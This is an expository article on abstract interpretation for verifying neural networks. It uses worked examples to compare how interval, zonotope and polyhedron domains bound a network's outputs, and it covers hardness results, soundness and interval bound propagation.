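# Interval, zonotope and polyhedron abstract domains for neural network verification

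## How a shape can prove something about every input at once

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as specified on every input in some region. Some methods enclose the region in a simple geometric shape and then compute, layer by layer, new shapes that contain everything the network can produce from it. If the last shape contains only acceptable outputs, the property holds for every input in the region, including the infinitely many untested ones. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a theory developed in the 1970s for analysing ordinary programs. In this theory, a family of shapes that a verifier may use is called an abstract domain. The main families are intervals (boxes), zonotopes (stretched and sheared boxes, often projected from a higher dimension) and convex polyhedra. They differ in how closely they fit the values they enclose and in how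 much computation they need.

### Networks and robustness

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An affine layer computes Wx + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, using weights W and constants b learned in training. An activation function then acts on each number separately. The usual choice is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The convolutional layers of image classifiers are also affine, with many zero and repeated weights. In a classifier, the final layer produces one score per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. The activations cause all the difficulty in verification, because without them the whole chain would be a single affine map.

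We cannot prove that an image classifier is fully correct, because nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a cat. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, therefore considers properties that can be defined, of which local robustness is the most studied. Let c be an image, ε a small number, and X the set of all images whose pixels each differ from those of c by at most ε. The network is locally robust at c if it gives every image in X the same label as c. If that label is k, then score k must exceed score j for every x in X and every other label j.

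Other properties also require that, for every x in a region X, the output N(x) lies in an acceptable set C. For example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks always output the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the verifier DeepPoly, work through a toy network with two inputs. A person can solve it exactly, which makes it a good yardstick for boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra alike. The inputs x1 and x2 may take any values in [-1, 1], like an image of two pixels, and the network computes:

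- x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2
- x5 = ReLU(x3) and x6 = ReLU(x4)
- x7 = x5 + x6 and x8 = x5 − x6
- x9 = ReLU(x7) and x10 = ReLU(x8)
- x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 and x12 = x10

The outputs are x11 and x12, and the property to prove is x11 > x12: the first label wins everywhere on the square.

Start with the difference of the outputs, because most of the network drops out of it. The term x10 appears in both, so x11 − x12 = x9 + 1. And x7 is a sum of two ReLU outputs, hence never negative, so x9 = x7. That leaves the range of x7 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), which takes four cases:

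- Both ReLUs output 0, and x7 = 0.
- Only the first is positive, and x7 = x1 + x2, at most 2.
- Only the second is positive, and x7 = x1 − x2, at most 2.
- Both are positive, and x7 = 2·x1, at most 2, because x2 cancels.

So x7 lies in [0, 2]. It reaches 0 at the input (-1, 0) and 2 at the input (1, 1). The difference x11 − x12 therefore ranges over exactly [1, 3], and the property holds with a margin of 1.

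Since x5 is at most 2 and x6 is at least 0, x10 is at most 2, and it equals 2 at the input (1, 1). So the output x12 ranges over [0, 2]. The other output is x11 = x7 + x10 + 1, where x7 and x10 each lie in [0, 2]. Both are 0 at (-1, 0) and both are 2 at (1, 1), so x11 ranges over [1, 5]. Every value between these extremes occurs because the network is continuous and the input square has no gaps.

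| Quantity | Exact range |
|---|---|
| x3, x4, x8 | [-2, 2] |
| x5, x6, x7, x9, x10 | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 5] |
| x12 | [0, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | [1, 3] |

Three of the four ReLUs are unstable, meaning their inputs (x3, x4 and x8) can be negative or positive within the region. The fourth changes nothing because its input, x7, is never negative.

### Why testing and exact search both run out

There are two obvious ways to scale this up: try every input, or go through every case. Both fail.

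In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues count the images an attacker can make from one picture of a handwritten 8. The attacker may brighten any of the 84 pixels whose intensity exceeds 0.915, each independently, up to full white. With 64-bit floating-point values, each of these pixels has some fifty trillion possible settings, which gives more than 10^1154 different images. Singh and colleagues allow only two values for each of the 784 pixels in a standard digit image, which still gives 2^784 images. Testing can refute robustness by finding a misclassified image, but no feasible number of tests can prove that none exists.

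One method that does finish is to check every combination of ReLU states, where each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs 0). Under each combination the network is an affine map, and linear programming can quickly determine whether a bad output occurs. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations. The toy network has up to 16, and each collision-avoidance network, with 300 ReLUs, has up to 2^300. Katz and colleagues could handle the collision-avoidance networks only because their algorithm delays splitting a ReLU into its two cases until it has to, and in practice most ReLUs rarely needed splitting.

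Might a cleverer algorithm avoid the explosion altogether? In general, almost certainly not. Katz and colleagues stated that finding an input that violates a property is NP-complete, which places it among the problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The claim was right but the proof had holes, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired. One repair shows rather well where the hardness comes from. The proof has to turn a logic puzzle into a network, so it needs a way to force a real-valued input to be either 0 or 1. The original gadget forced nothing: every input between 0 and 1 passed its test. The replacement computes

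z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which equals 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1. Two ReLUs and the demand that z = 0 thus make a continuous input behave like a bit. Once the inputs are bits, 1 − x computes "not", and 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − w) computes "x or y or w". A network can then encode any formula of 3-SAT, the standard hard puzzle, in such a way that a violating input exists precisely when the formula has a solution.

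A verifier has to decide the opposite question, whether all inputs satisfy the property. This problem is therefore coNP-hard, where coNP is the class of problems whose complements are in NP. One on/off pattern is enough to prove that the property fails, because a linear program can then find a violating input. Proofs that the property holds cannot in general be comparably short unless NP and coNP coincide.

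Restricting the network does little to make verification easier. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verification is coNP-hard for networks with two layers and a single output. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (October 2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, showed that it is also coNP-complete for deep networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. Complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN solve this same problem, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out.

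*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hard cases do not depend on weights that line up too perfectly to arise in practice. Even with random noise added to every weight of an adversarially chosen network, no exact verifier can run in polynomial expected time on all such networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. These are all worst-case results. They rule out a method that is exact and fast on every network, but Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

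### Shapes, transformers and soundness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every property correctly. Methods built on shapes have to give up one of these, and they give up completeness because an unsound verifier is of little use for safety.

An abstract domain is a family of shapes defined by constraints of one fixed kind. For boxes, each constraint has the form l ≤ xi ≤ u. The computer stores only the shape's description, a, which is a finite list of numbers. The concretisation of a, written γ(a), is the set of actual points that satisfy the constraints, and it is usually infinite. An abstract transformer for a layer f is a rule f# that takes the description of a shape before the layer and returns the description of a shape after it. Albarghouthi gives a simple example: for f(x) = x + 1 and the interval [l,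 u], the transformer returns [l + 1, u + 1], which takes two additions even when the interval contains infinitely many numbers.

The transformer is sound if, for every shape a in the domain,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

In words, the new shape contains every output the layer can produce from points in the old shape, and it may also contain points the layer can't produce. When a ReLU is unstable, the true set of outputs often has a bend that no shape in the family can match exactly, so the transformer must cover that set with a larger shape. A transformer is more precise when it adds less to the true set.

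If the analysis of each layer is sound, so is the analysis of the whole network. Suppose the network applies layers f1, f2, …, fL in turn, and a starting shape a0 contains the input region X. For robustness with a fixed ε, a box fits X exactly. The analysis computes a1 = f1#(a0), a2 = f2#(a1), and so on up to aL. A short induction shows that for any x in X, the values after layer i lie in γ(ai).

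- For i = 0 this is true by the choice of a0.
- Suppose it is true for i − 1, so that the values v before layer i lie in γ(ai−1). Then fi(v) lies in fi(γ(ai−1)), and soundness of the transformer places that set inside γ(ai).

After the last layer, N(x) lies in γ(aL) for every x in X. If γ(aL) lies inside the acceptable set C, the property holds, and the verifier has proved it in a single pass without searching over cases. Each layer rule only has to be proved sound once, on paper, and the guarantee then covers every network that uses that kind of layer, at any depth.

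The same induction shows where looseness builds up. The condition covers every point of γ(a), including spurious points that no real input reaches. The shape after layer four must therefore contain the images of any spurious points introduced at layer three, and it may add more of its own.

If the final shape sticks out of C, either the property is false or the shape is too loose, and the shape alone is not enough to tell which. In the toy network, the tightest possible box around the outputs is given by their exact ranges, x11 in [1, 5] and x12 in [0, 2]. That box contains the point x11 = 1, x12 = 2, where the second label wins. No input produces this point, because x12 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), where x11 is 5. The property is true, but the proof fails because a box cannot represent the fact that the two outputs rise together. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by treating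 the difference x11 − x12 as an extra variable and tracing it back to the inputs.

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) uses the established term "false alarm" for a correct program that an analysis fails to prove correct. A point in the last shape that violates the property is at most a hint that the property fails, because the analysis does not identify an input that produces that point. Refuting the property requires an actual input from X that the network gets wrong.

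### From program analysis to AI2

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory of abstract interpretation in 1977, with ordinary software in mind. The industrial analyser Astrée, which Urban and Miné describe, combines more than 40 abstract domains to prove that aircraft control code has no run-time errors. It can handle programs of a few million lines and raises very few false alarms. A feedforward network is simpler than such code in one way, because it has no loops, and much of the classical machinery exists to handle loops. But it is hard to analyse because it has thousands of variables, nearly all of which depend on one another.

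Early attempts at verification used tiny networks. Urban and Miné credit the first formal verification of a neural network to Pulina and Tacchella, who replaced the activation functions with piecewise approximations and gave the result to a constraint solver. The network in their case study had three hidden neurons, and making the approximation ten times as precise made the encoding a hundred times as large.

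AI2 extended this approach to realistic networks in 2018. Gehr and colleagues presented it as the first sound and scalable analyser for deep networks, including convolutional ones. They rewrote each layer as a set of affine maps with conditions attached. For instance, a ReLU on coordinate i becomes "if xi ≥ 0, leave the vector alone; if xi < 0, set xi to 0". To analyse these maps, a domain only needs to apply an affine map to a shape, cut a shape with a linear constraint, and enclose two shapes in one. Each operation may return a shape larger than the exact result, as long as it contains that result. Any domain with these operations fits into the same analyser, and Gehr and colleagues ran AI2 with boxes and with zonotopes on the same networks.

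## The same four points enclosed by a box, a zonotope and a polyhedron

Because AI2 accepts any domain with the right operations, one can keep the network fixed and change only the shape. Gehr and colleagues illustrate the difference with four points in the plane:

X = {(0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2)}.

Each point represents the values of two neurons on one input. All three shapes fit the box-shaped input region of a robustness problem exactly, and they differ only once a layer has turned that region into a lopsided set like X.

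### Three kinds of constraint

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, define the three domains by the constraints that each allows on the variables x1, …, xn. The constants a and b are new ones in each line:

- Interval: a ≤ xi ≤ b, one such pair of bounds for each variable.
- Zonotope: xi = ai + Σj bij·εj, one such equation for each variable, with every εj in [-1, 1].
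- Polyhedron: Σi ai·xi ≤ b, as many such inequalities as the shape needs.

Unlike the other two forms, the zonotope form uses extra variables, the noise symbols εj. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010) describes each symbol as an independent part of the total uncertainty, unknown but bounded, with a coefficient that gives its size. When one symbol appears in the equations of two variables, those variables move together. The symbols range over a cube with one dimension per symbol, and the equations map that cube into the space of the variables. The constants ai give the zonotope's centre. The coefficients of a single symbol form a generator, a direction along which the zonotope extends equally far both ways from the centre. Every zonotope is therefore symmetric about its centre.

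*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives the same zonotope as Yang and colleagues for one set of points, but with ε2 and ε3 swapped. The names of the symbols don't matter as long as each name means the same thing in every equation.

The three families are nested. A box is a zonotope in which each variable has its own symbol, and a zonotope is a polyhedron because each of its faces corresponds to a linear inequality. A larger family therefore always contains a shape at least as tight as any in a smaller one, though the verifier still has to find it.

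### Fitting the shapes to X

The box spans the smallest to the largest value of each coordinate, which gives 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3, a square of area 4.

For the zonotope, Gehr and colleagues use three noise symbols:

x1 = 1 + ½ε1 + ½ε2
x2 = 2 + ½ε1 + ½ε3

All four points fit, each at a corner of the cube of symbols:

| Point | ε1 | ε2 | ε3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| (1, 1) | -1 | 1 | -1 |
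| (1, 3) | 1 | -1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | -1 |

Each coordinate has the same range as in the box. But ε1 appears in both equations, and subtracting one from the other cancels it and gives x1 − x2 = -1 + ½ε2 − ½ε3, which lies between -2 and 0. The zonotope is the box with this constraint added. The constraint cuts a triangle of area ½ off each of the corners (2, 1) and (0, 3), leaving a hexagon of area 3.

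The polyhedron has four inequalities:

x2 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ x1, x1 + x2 ≤ 4, x2 ≤ 2·x1 + 1.

Each point of X satisfies all four inequalities, two of them with equality, so the points are the corners of this shape. For instance, (0, 1) lies where the lines x2 = 1 and x2 = 2·x1 + 1 meet. The area of the shape is 2.

Gehr and colleagues compare the fits by counting points with whole-number coordinates. The box contains 9, the zonotope 7 and the polyhedron 5, while X itself has 4. All other points in the three shapes are spurious, including those without whole-number coordinates. The polyhedron's only spurious whole-number point is (1, 2), halfway between the points (1, 1) and (1, 3) of X. A convex shape that contains both ends of a segment also contains its midpoint, so no domain of convex shapes can exclude (1, 2).

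Including the point (1, 2) is enough to make some proofs fail. A small network can compute |x1 − 1| + |x2 − 2| with four ReLUs, two for each absolute value. Its output is at least 1 on all of X but 0 at (1, 2), so no single convex enclosure of X is enough to prove that the output is positive on X. Several shapes together might be enough. BUGSENG's *Numerical Abstractions and the Parma Polyhedra Library* (2008) shows a scatter of points covered by three small boxes instead of one large one.

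### One affine layer

We now apply the map y1 = 2·x1 − x2, y2 = x2, and try to prove that y1 ≥ -2. At the four points, y1 is -1, 1, -1 and 2, so the property is true for all of them.

| Shape | Area | Range of y1 | y1 ≥ -2 | y1 ≥ -1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 4 | [-3, 3] | not proved | not proved |
| Zonotope | 3 | [-2, 2] | proved | not proved |
| Polyhedron | 2 | [-1, 2] | proved | proved |

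The box fails to prove y1 ≥ -2 because it contains the corner (0, 3), where y1 is -3. The zonotope excludes that corner, and its lowest value of y1 is exactly -2, at (0, 2), so it proves the property with no margin. Only the polyhedron could prove the stronger property y1 ≥ -1, which is also true.

The polyhedron's range is exact because a linear function on a polygon takes its largest and smallest values at corners, and here every corner is a point of X. The range is also exact for any other finite set of points and any weighted sum of their coordinates.

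The box loses precision when it encloses X and again at the layer, although the second loss isn't visible in the range of y1. The map doubles areas and turns the box into a slanted parallelogram of area 8, which the interval domain has to enclose in the box [-3, 3] × [1, 3], of area 12. The images of the zonotope and the polyhedron have areas 6 and 4, and their domains represent them exactly.

### Telling the two losses apart

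Yang and colleagues have an example with two layers that allows the losses to be measured separately. Their set is {(1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 1)}. These are AI2's points upside down (replace x2 by 3 − x2), so the three enclosures again have areas 4, 3 and 2. The layers are

y1 = x1 + 2·x2, y2 = x1 − x2
z1 = y1 + y2, z2 = -y1 + y2

Start with boxes, one layer at a time. The box around the points is [0, 2] × [0, 2]. It gives y1 in [0, 6] and y2 in [-2, 2], and these give z1 in [-2, 8] and z2 in [-8, 2]. (The paper prints [-2, 8] for both, but the second is a misprint: -y1 + y2 can be as low as -6 − 2.)

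Alternatively, we can multiply the two layers together before using the box. Substituting for y1 and y2, we get z1 = 2·x1 + x2 and z2 = -3·x2. The same starting box then gives z1 in [0, 6] and z2 in [-6, 0].

With the zonotope, the order makes no difference. It starts as x1 = 1 − ½ε1 − ½ε3 and x2 = 1 + ½ε1 + ½ε2, and each layer only adds up coefficients:

z1 = 3 − ½ε1 + ½ε2 − ε3
z2 = -3 − (3/2)ε1 − (3/2)ε2

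Each variable can differ from its constant by at most the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so z1 lies in [1, 5] and z2 in [-6, 0].

| Method | z1 | z2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, layer by layer | [-2, 8] | [-8, 2] |
| One box, layers multiplied together | [0, 6] | [-6, 0] |
| Zonotope | [1, 5] | [-6, 0] |
| Polyhedron (exact) | [2, 5] | [-6, 0] |

The true range of z1 is 3 wide. Enclosing the points in a box widens it to 6, and passing boxes through the layers separately widens it to 10. The true range of z2 is already 6 wide, so the initial box does not widen it, and propagation alone widens it to 10.

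The bound z1 ≤ 8 comes from the spurious point y1 = 6, y2 = 2. In fact, y1 reaches 6 only at the input (2, 2), where y2 is 0. The box after the first layer does not record this relation, so the second layer adds the two extremes. Each layer's rule still returns the smallest box that contains the image of the box it receives. Yang and colleagues point out that in domains that record few or no relations between variables, combining the best possible analysis of each step often does not give the best possible analysis of the whole chain.

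Multiplying the layers together usually can't fix this, because a real network has ReLUs between them. The layers can be merged only where the verifier has already established that each ReLU is always on or always off within the region.

Propagation adds no error to the zonotope here, so its remaining error, 1 at the lower bound of z1, comes entirely from the first enclosure. The error arises at (0, 1), a corner of the zonotope that is not in the set, where 2·x1 + x2 is only 1. The polyhedron excludes this point because one of its four constraints is 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 2.

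### Which sets have a best enclosure

Every finite set of points has a smallest enclosing box, whose bounds are the minimum and maximum of each coordinate. Every other box that encloses the set contains this one. The set also has a smallest enclosing polyhedron, the convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of the points. Any convex shape that contains the points must also contain their weighted averages, so it contains the hull.

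An infinite set may have no best enclosing polyhedron. *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) gives the disc as an example. For any polygon around a disc, another straight cut can always remove part of a corner without touching the disc. ReLU networks avoid this difficulty in principle because they are built from finitely many affine pieces. They map a box to a finite collection of bounded polyhedra, whose convex hull is also a polyhedron. Networks with smoothly curved activation functions have no such guarantee.

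Even four points generally have no best enclosing zonotope. The hull of X has no centre of symmetry, so it is not a zonotope, and any zonotope around X must include extra area, which can be placed in different ways. *Zonotopes as Bounding Volumes* (Guibas, Nguyen and Zhang, 2003), a paper on tight containers for collision detection, shows that in the plane, the smallest enclosing zonotope with a given centre is the hull of the points and their reflections through that centre. AI2's hexagon is the result for the centre (1, 2).

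Moving the centre to (1, 1.5) gives a different zonotope:

x1 = 1 + ½ε1 + ½ε2
x2 = 1.5 − ½ε1 + ε2

It is a parallelogram with corners (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 3), and its area is also 3. Neither shape contains the other, because (1, 0) is only in the parallelogram and (2, 3) is only in the hexagon.

Could some smaller zonotope around X fit inside both? Suppose one did.

- Inside the hexagon, its x1 would have to run exactly from 0 to 2 and its x2 exactly from 1 to 3, since X already reaches those limits. Its centre would be (1, 2), where x1 + x2 = 3.
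- Inside the parallelogram, its x1 + x2 would have to run exactly from 1 to 4, for the same reason. At its centre x1 + x2 would be 2.5.

A zonotope has one centre, so no such shape exists, and hence no zonotope around X lies inside all the others.

On the parallelogram, 2·x1 − x2 equals 0.5 + 1.5·ε1, which ranges over exactly [-1, 2], so the parallelogram proves y1 ≥ -1, which the hexagon could not. But it only gives x2 ≥ 0, which is weaker than the hexagon's x2 ≥ 1 and weaker even than the box's bound. Which zonotope is better depends on the property the later layers need, so the verifier cannot determine this until that property is known.

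Size doesn't determine a single best zonotope either. Guibas and colleagues proved that the smallest area always occurs at one of finitely many candidate centres, which are the crossings of certain lines. X has six candidates, four giving area 3 and two giving area 4, so no zonotope around X has an area below 3. But infinitely many have area exactly 3, including one for every centre on the segment from (1, 1.5) to (1, 2). By another measure of size, such as the total length of the generators, the hexagon is smaller, at about 1.71 against 1.83.

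The reflection trick doesn't work in three or more dimensions. Torres (2024), in *On Finding the Closest Zonotope to a Polytope in Hausdorff Distance*, notes that zonotopes and centrally symmetric polytopes are the same only in the plane. An octahedron, for instance, is symmetric about its centre but has triangular faces, which no zonotope has. Guibas and colleagues knew of no simple way to find the best zonotope in three or more dimensions, even for a given centre. Torres improves a candidate zonotope step by step until it reaches a critical point, which may not be the best fit overall.

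A verifier such as AI2 also faces this problem inside the network, each time it cuts a shape at a ReLU and encloses the pieces in a single shape. Ghorbal and colleagues point out that the intersection of two zonotopes may not be a zonotope and may have no best zonotope around it. For the step that encloses two zonotopes in one, *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* (2009) seeks a minimal upper bound, an enclosure that can't be made smaller and still contain both, though a different enclosure may be equally good. Its method finds a minimal bound in some cases and only a tight one in the rest. By contrast, two polyhedra always have a smallest polyhedron around them.

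### Faces in many dimensions

The polyhedron gives exact bounds on every linear property. In the plane it also has a short description, because the hull of k points has at most k edges, but in higher dimensions the number of faces can become very large.

In n dimensions, 2n points have 1 or -1 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others. Their convex hull is the set where |x1| + … + |xn| ≤ 1. Writing this set as linear constraints takes 2^n inequalities, one for each choice of signs in ±x1 ± x2 … ± xn ≤ 1, and none of them is redundant. In 16 dimensions, the hull of the 32 points needs 65,536 inequalities, while the smallest box around them needs only 32 bounds.

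Storing a polyhedron's corners instead of its faces can mean storing far more items. Miné gives the example of a cube in n dimensions, which has 2n faces and 2^n corners. When Zaffanella timed the conversion from faces to corners, a plain method took 0.12 seconds in 13 dimensions and 7 seconds in 16. Neural networks can need far more dimensions, since a single layer may have hundreds of neurons.

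Zonotopes can also have many faces, but the verifier never has to list them. In three dimensions, a zonotope with 100 generators can have 9,900 faces, yet its centre and generators take only 303 numbers to store.

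## Intervals: the cheapest bounds and how they loosen

A box takes even fewer numbers to store than a zonotope. Interval bound propagation passes boxes through a network layer by layer. It takes little more computation than running the network, but its bounds can be very loose, and most of the looseness comes from the affine layers rather than the ReLUs.

### Centre and radius

An interval [l, u] has a centre c = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. For a box, c and r are lists with one entry per neuron. An affine layer Wx + b turns this box into a new one with

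centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. To see why, write an input as c + d, where each entry dj lies between -rj and rj. Output i is then entry i of Wc + b, plus Σj Wij·dj. The sum is largest when every dj is as far from zero as possible and has the same sign as Wij, which gives Σj |Wij|·rj.

For example, Albarghouthi bounds 3x + 2y for x in [5, 10] and y in [20, 30]. The centre is 3·7.5 + 2·25 = 72.5 and the radius is 3·2.5 + 2·5 = 17.5, so the range is [55, 90].

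A verifier could also work with the endpoints directly, but handling negative weights then requires more computation. An upper bound on the output needs the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights. Each endpoint therefore takes two matrix products, for a total of four. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that using the centre and radius takes only two in total.

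Endpoints are more convenient for the ReLU, which never decreases and so maps [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same rule works for other increasing activations such as the sigmoid. The verifier therefore switches between the two forms at each layer, which takes little computation compared with the matrix products. Running the network on one input takes one matrix product per layer, so the whole analysis takes about as much computation as two such runs.

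### Where the bounds are exact

The derivation of the radius shows that a box gives the exact range of a single affine function whose inputs vary independently. If the input region is a box, each first-layer neuron therefore gets its exact range. An increasing activation preserves exactness because it maps the endpoints of the true range to the endpoints of the new one.

Interval bounds can be exact for deeper networks too, depending on how the network computes its function. Take the function that clips x to [0, 1], for x in [0, 2]. One network computes it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Intervals give [0, 2] for the first term and [0, 1] for the second, hence [-1, 2] for the difference. Another network computes the same function as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). Intervals give [0, 2] for the inner ReLU and [0, 1] for the outer one, hence [0, 1] for the output, which is exact.

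Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) use the second form as a building block in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They prove that for every increasing or decreasing function of one variable made of finitely many connected straight pieces, some ReLU network computes the function and has exact interval bounds on every input interval. An increasing function is a constant plus a sum of clipped ramps. All the ramps are lowest at the left end of the input interval and highest at the right end, so adding their ranges gives the exact range of the sum. No ReLU network that computes |x|, which falls and then rises, has exact interval bounds on every input interval.

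### The dependency problem

Yang and colleagues give a small example with no ReLUs at all. The inputs x1 and x2 lie in [0, 1], and the layers compute

y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2
z = y1 + y2

Intervals give y1 in [0, 2] and y2 in [-1, 1], which are both exact, and then z in [-1, 3]. But z = 2·x1, so its true range is [0, 2]. Reaching the upper bound of 3 would take y1 = 2, which requires x2 = 1, and y2 = 1, which requires x2 = 0, at the same time.

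Interval arithmetic treats the operands of each sum as independent, even when they come from the same inputs. This is called the dependency problem. Rump and Kashiwagi note in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic* that even X − X is not zero for an interval X of positive width, whether the computer stores endpoints or a centre and a radius.

The radius rule gives the exact loss of precision. Passing a box through two affine layers separately gives the radius |W2||W1|r, while multiplying the layers together first gives |W2W1|r. The two differ when terms of opposite sign cancel in the product W2W1. In the example, W2W1 is (2, 0) because x2 cancels, but |W2||W1| is (2, 2). With input radii of ½, the radius of z is 2 when the layers are handled separately and 1 when they are multiplied first.

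Cancellation of this kind can decide whether a proof succeeds. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy network that outputs a steering angle for an aircraft, which must stay below 20. Its inputs are the distance x of an intruder, in [4, 6], and the angle y of its approach, in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, their ReLUs are always active, and the output is the first value minus the second. Intervals give [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which is too wide to prove the bound. The value 22 would require the input (6, 5) for the first neuron and (4, 1) for the second. The output simplifies to x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16] and so satisfies the bound.

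### The example network and its last layer

On the toy network from Singh and colleagues, with both inputs in [-1, 1], intervals give these bounds:

| Quantity | Interval bounds | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| x3, x4 | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] |
| x5, x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7, x9 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] |
| x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

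The first error appears at x7 = x5 + x6. This sum could reach 4 only if x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 were both 2, which would require x1 = 2. The error then passes through x9 to x11.

The property to prove is x11 > x12. Subtracting the output ranges gives x11 − x12 in [1 − 2, 7 − 0] = [−1, 7], so the proof fails. Better bounds on the outputs would not help, since even the tightest box around them does not record that both contain x10.

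The remedy is to fold the property into the last affine layer before computing any bounds there. Suppose the property concerns a weighted sum p·y of the outputs, and the last layer is y = Wx + b. Then

p·y = (pW)x + p·b,

which is a single affine function of the neurons before the last layer. In the toy network, x10 cancels and leaves x9 + 1. Since x9 lies in [0, 4], the difference lies in [1, 5], and the property holds. The lower bound of 1 is even exact, though the upper bound should be 3.

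Gowal and colleagues call this step elision of the last layer. Its bound is never looser than the one from the output box, and it adds very little computation. A robustness proof for a classifier with ten labels needs nine differences, so the verifier bounds nine affine functions instead of ten. But folding only recovers cancellations within the last layer, and the error at x7 remains.

### Growth with depth

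In a deep network, each layer can widen a box that earlier layers have already made too wide. For example, Rump and Kashiwagi mention that a square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box whose radii are √2 times larger. The rotation matrix has entries of ±1/√2, so each row of |W| sums to √2, and each further 45-degree rotation multiplies the radii by √2. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* uses this rotation as a simple example of exponential growth.

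After eight rotations every point is back where it started, so the true set is the original square, but the box is (√2)^8 = 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area. The box can still widen 16-fold with ReLUs between the rotations. For example, if the square has radius 1 and each layer adds 20 to its outputs, which the next layer subtracts, every ReLU stays active and the widening is the same.

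Numerical analysts call this growth the wrapping effect. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, demonstrates it on a signal filter that computes each value from the previous two:

xn = 1.8·xn−1 − 0.9·xn−2 + input.

With inputs that vary slightly, simulated values settle near 14. For the interval widths, the minus sign turns into a plus:

wn = 1.8·wn−1 + 0.9·wn−2 + width of the input.

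The width is 117 after 10 steps and about 10^33 after 100. In general, each step multiplies the true values by A but the interval widths by |A|. Here, in the long run, each step scales the true values by about 0.95 and the widths by about 2.2.

One remedy Revol tests is to multiply several steps together and apply intervals only to the product, so that the cancellations happen first. With enough steps in each product, the widths stop diverging. Another, due to Lohner, turns the axes of the box to follow the map, but this requires factorising a matrix at every step.

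Trained networks show similar growth. Yang and colleagues bounded the score for the digit 7 on one image, allowing any pixel with an intensity of at least 0.4 to brighten up to full white. For comparison, they ran Planet, a verifier that uses a constraint solver to get much tighter bounds.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Intervals | Planet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | [-46, 47] | [-5.6, -3.6] |
| 6 × 100 | [-1200, 1144] | [-14.5, -1.4] |
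| 9 × 200 | [-206,814, 231,106] | no result in an hour |

The interval bounds are about 47 times as wide as Planet's with three layers and 180 times as wide with six. The networks were trained separately, so they differ in weights as well as depth, but the growth in this ratio is consistent with accumulated wrapping.

### Symbolic propagation

Symbolic interval propagation merges affine layers wherever the ReLUs between them are stable. For each neuron, the verifier stores a linear expression in the inputs and computes numerical bounds from it. An affine layer adds up these expressions, so terms that should cancel do. If the bounds show that a ReLU is always on, its output keeps its input's expression, and if the ReLU is always off, its output is 0. On Yang and colleagues' example, this gives z = 2·x1 and the exact range [0, 2]. It also gives x + 2y for the steering network, and it would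 remove all the widening from the eight rotations.

ReluVal, the verifier that Wang and colleagues built on this idea, stores two expressions for each neuron, a lower bound and an upper bound. As *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes, each bound needs one coefficient per network input plus a constant. For a 784-pixel image, each bound therefore takes 785 numbers, while each bound of a plain interval takes one.

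An unstable ReLU's output is not a linear function of its input, so a linear expression cannot represent it exactly. ReluVal then keeps only numerical bounds on the output and drops its relation to the network's inputs. Yang and colleagues instead introduce a new symbol for the output, with a range from 0 to the upper bound. This also loses the output's dependence on the inputs, but if the output appears twice in a later sum, the two copies can still cancel.

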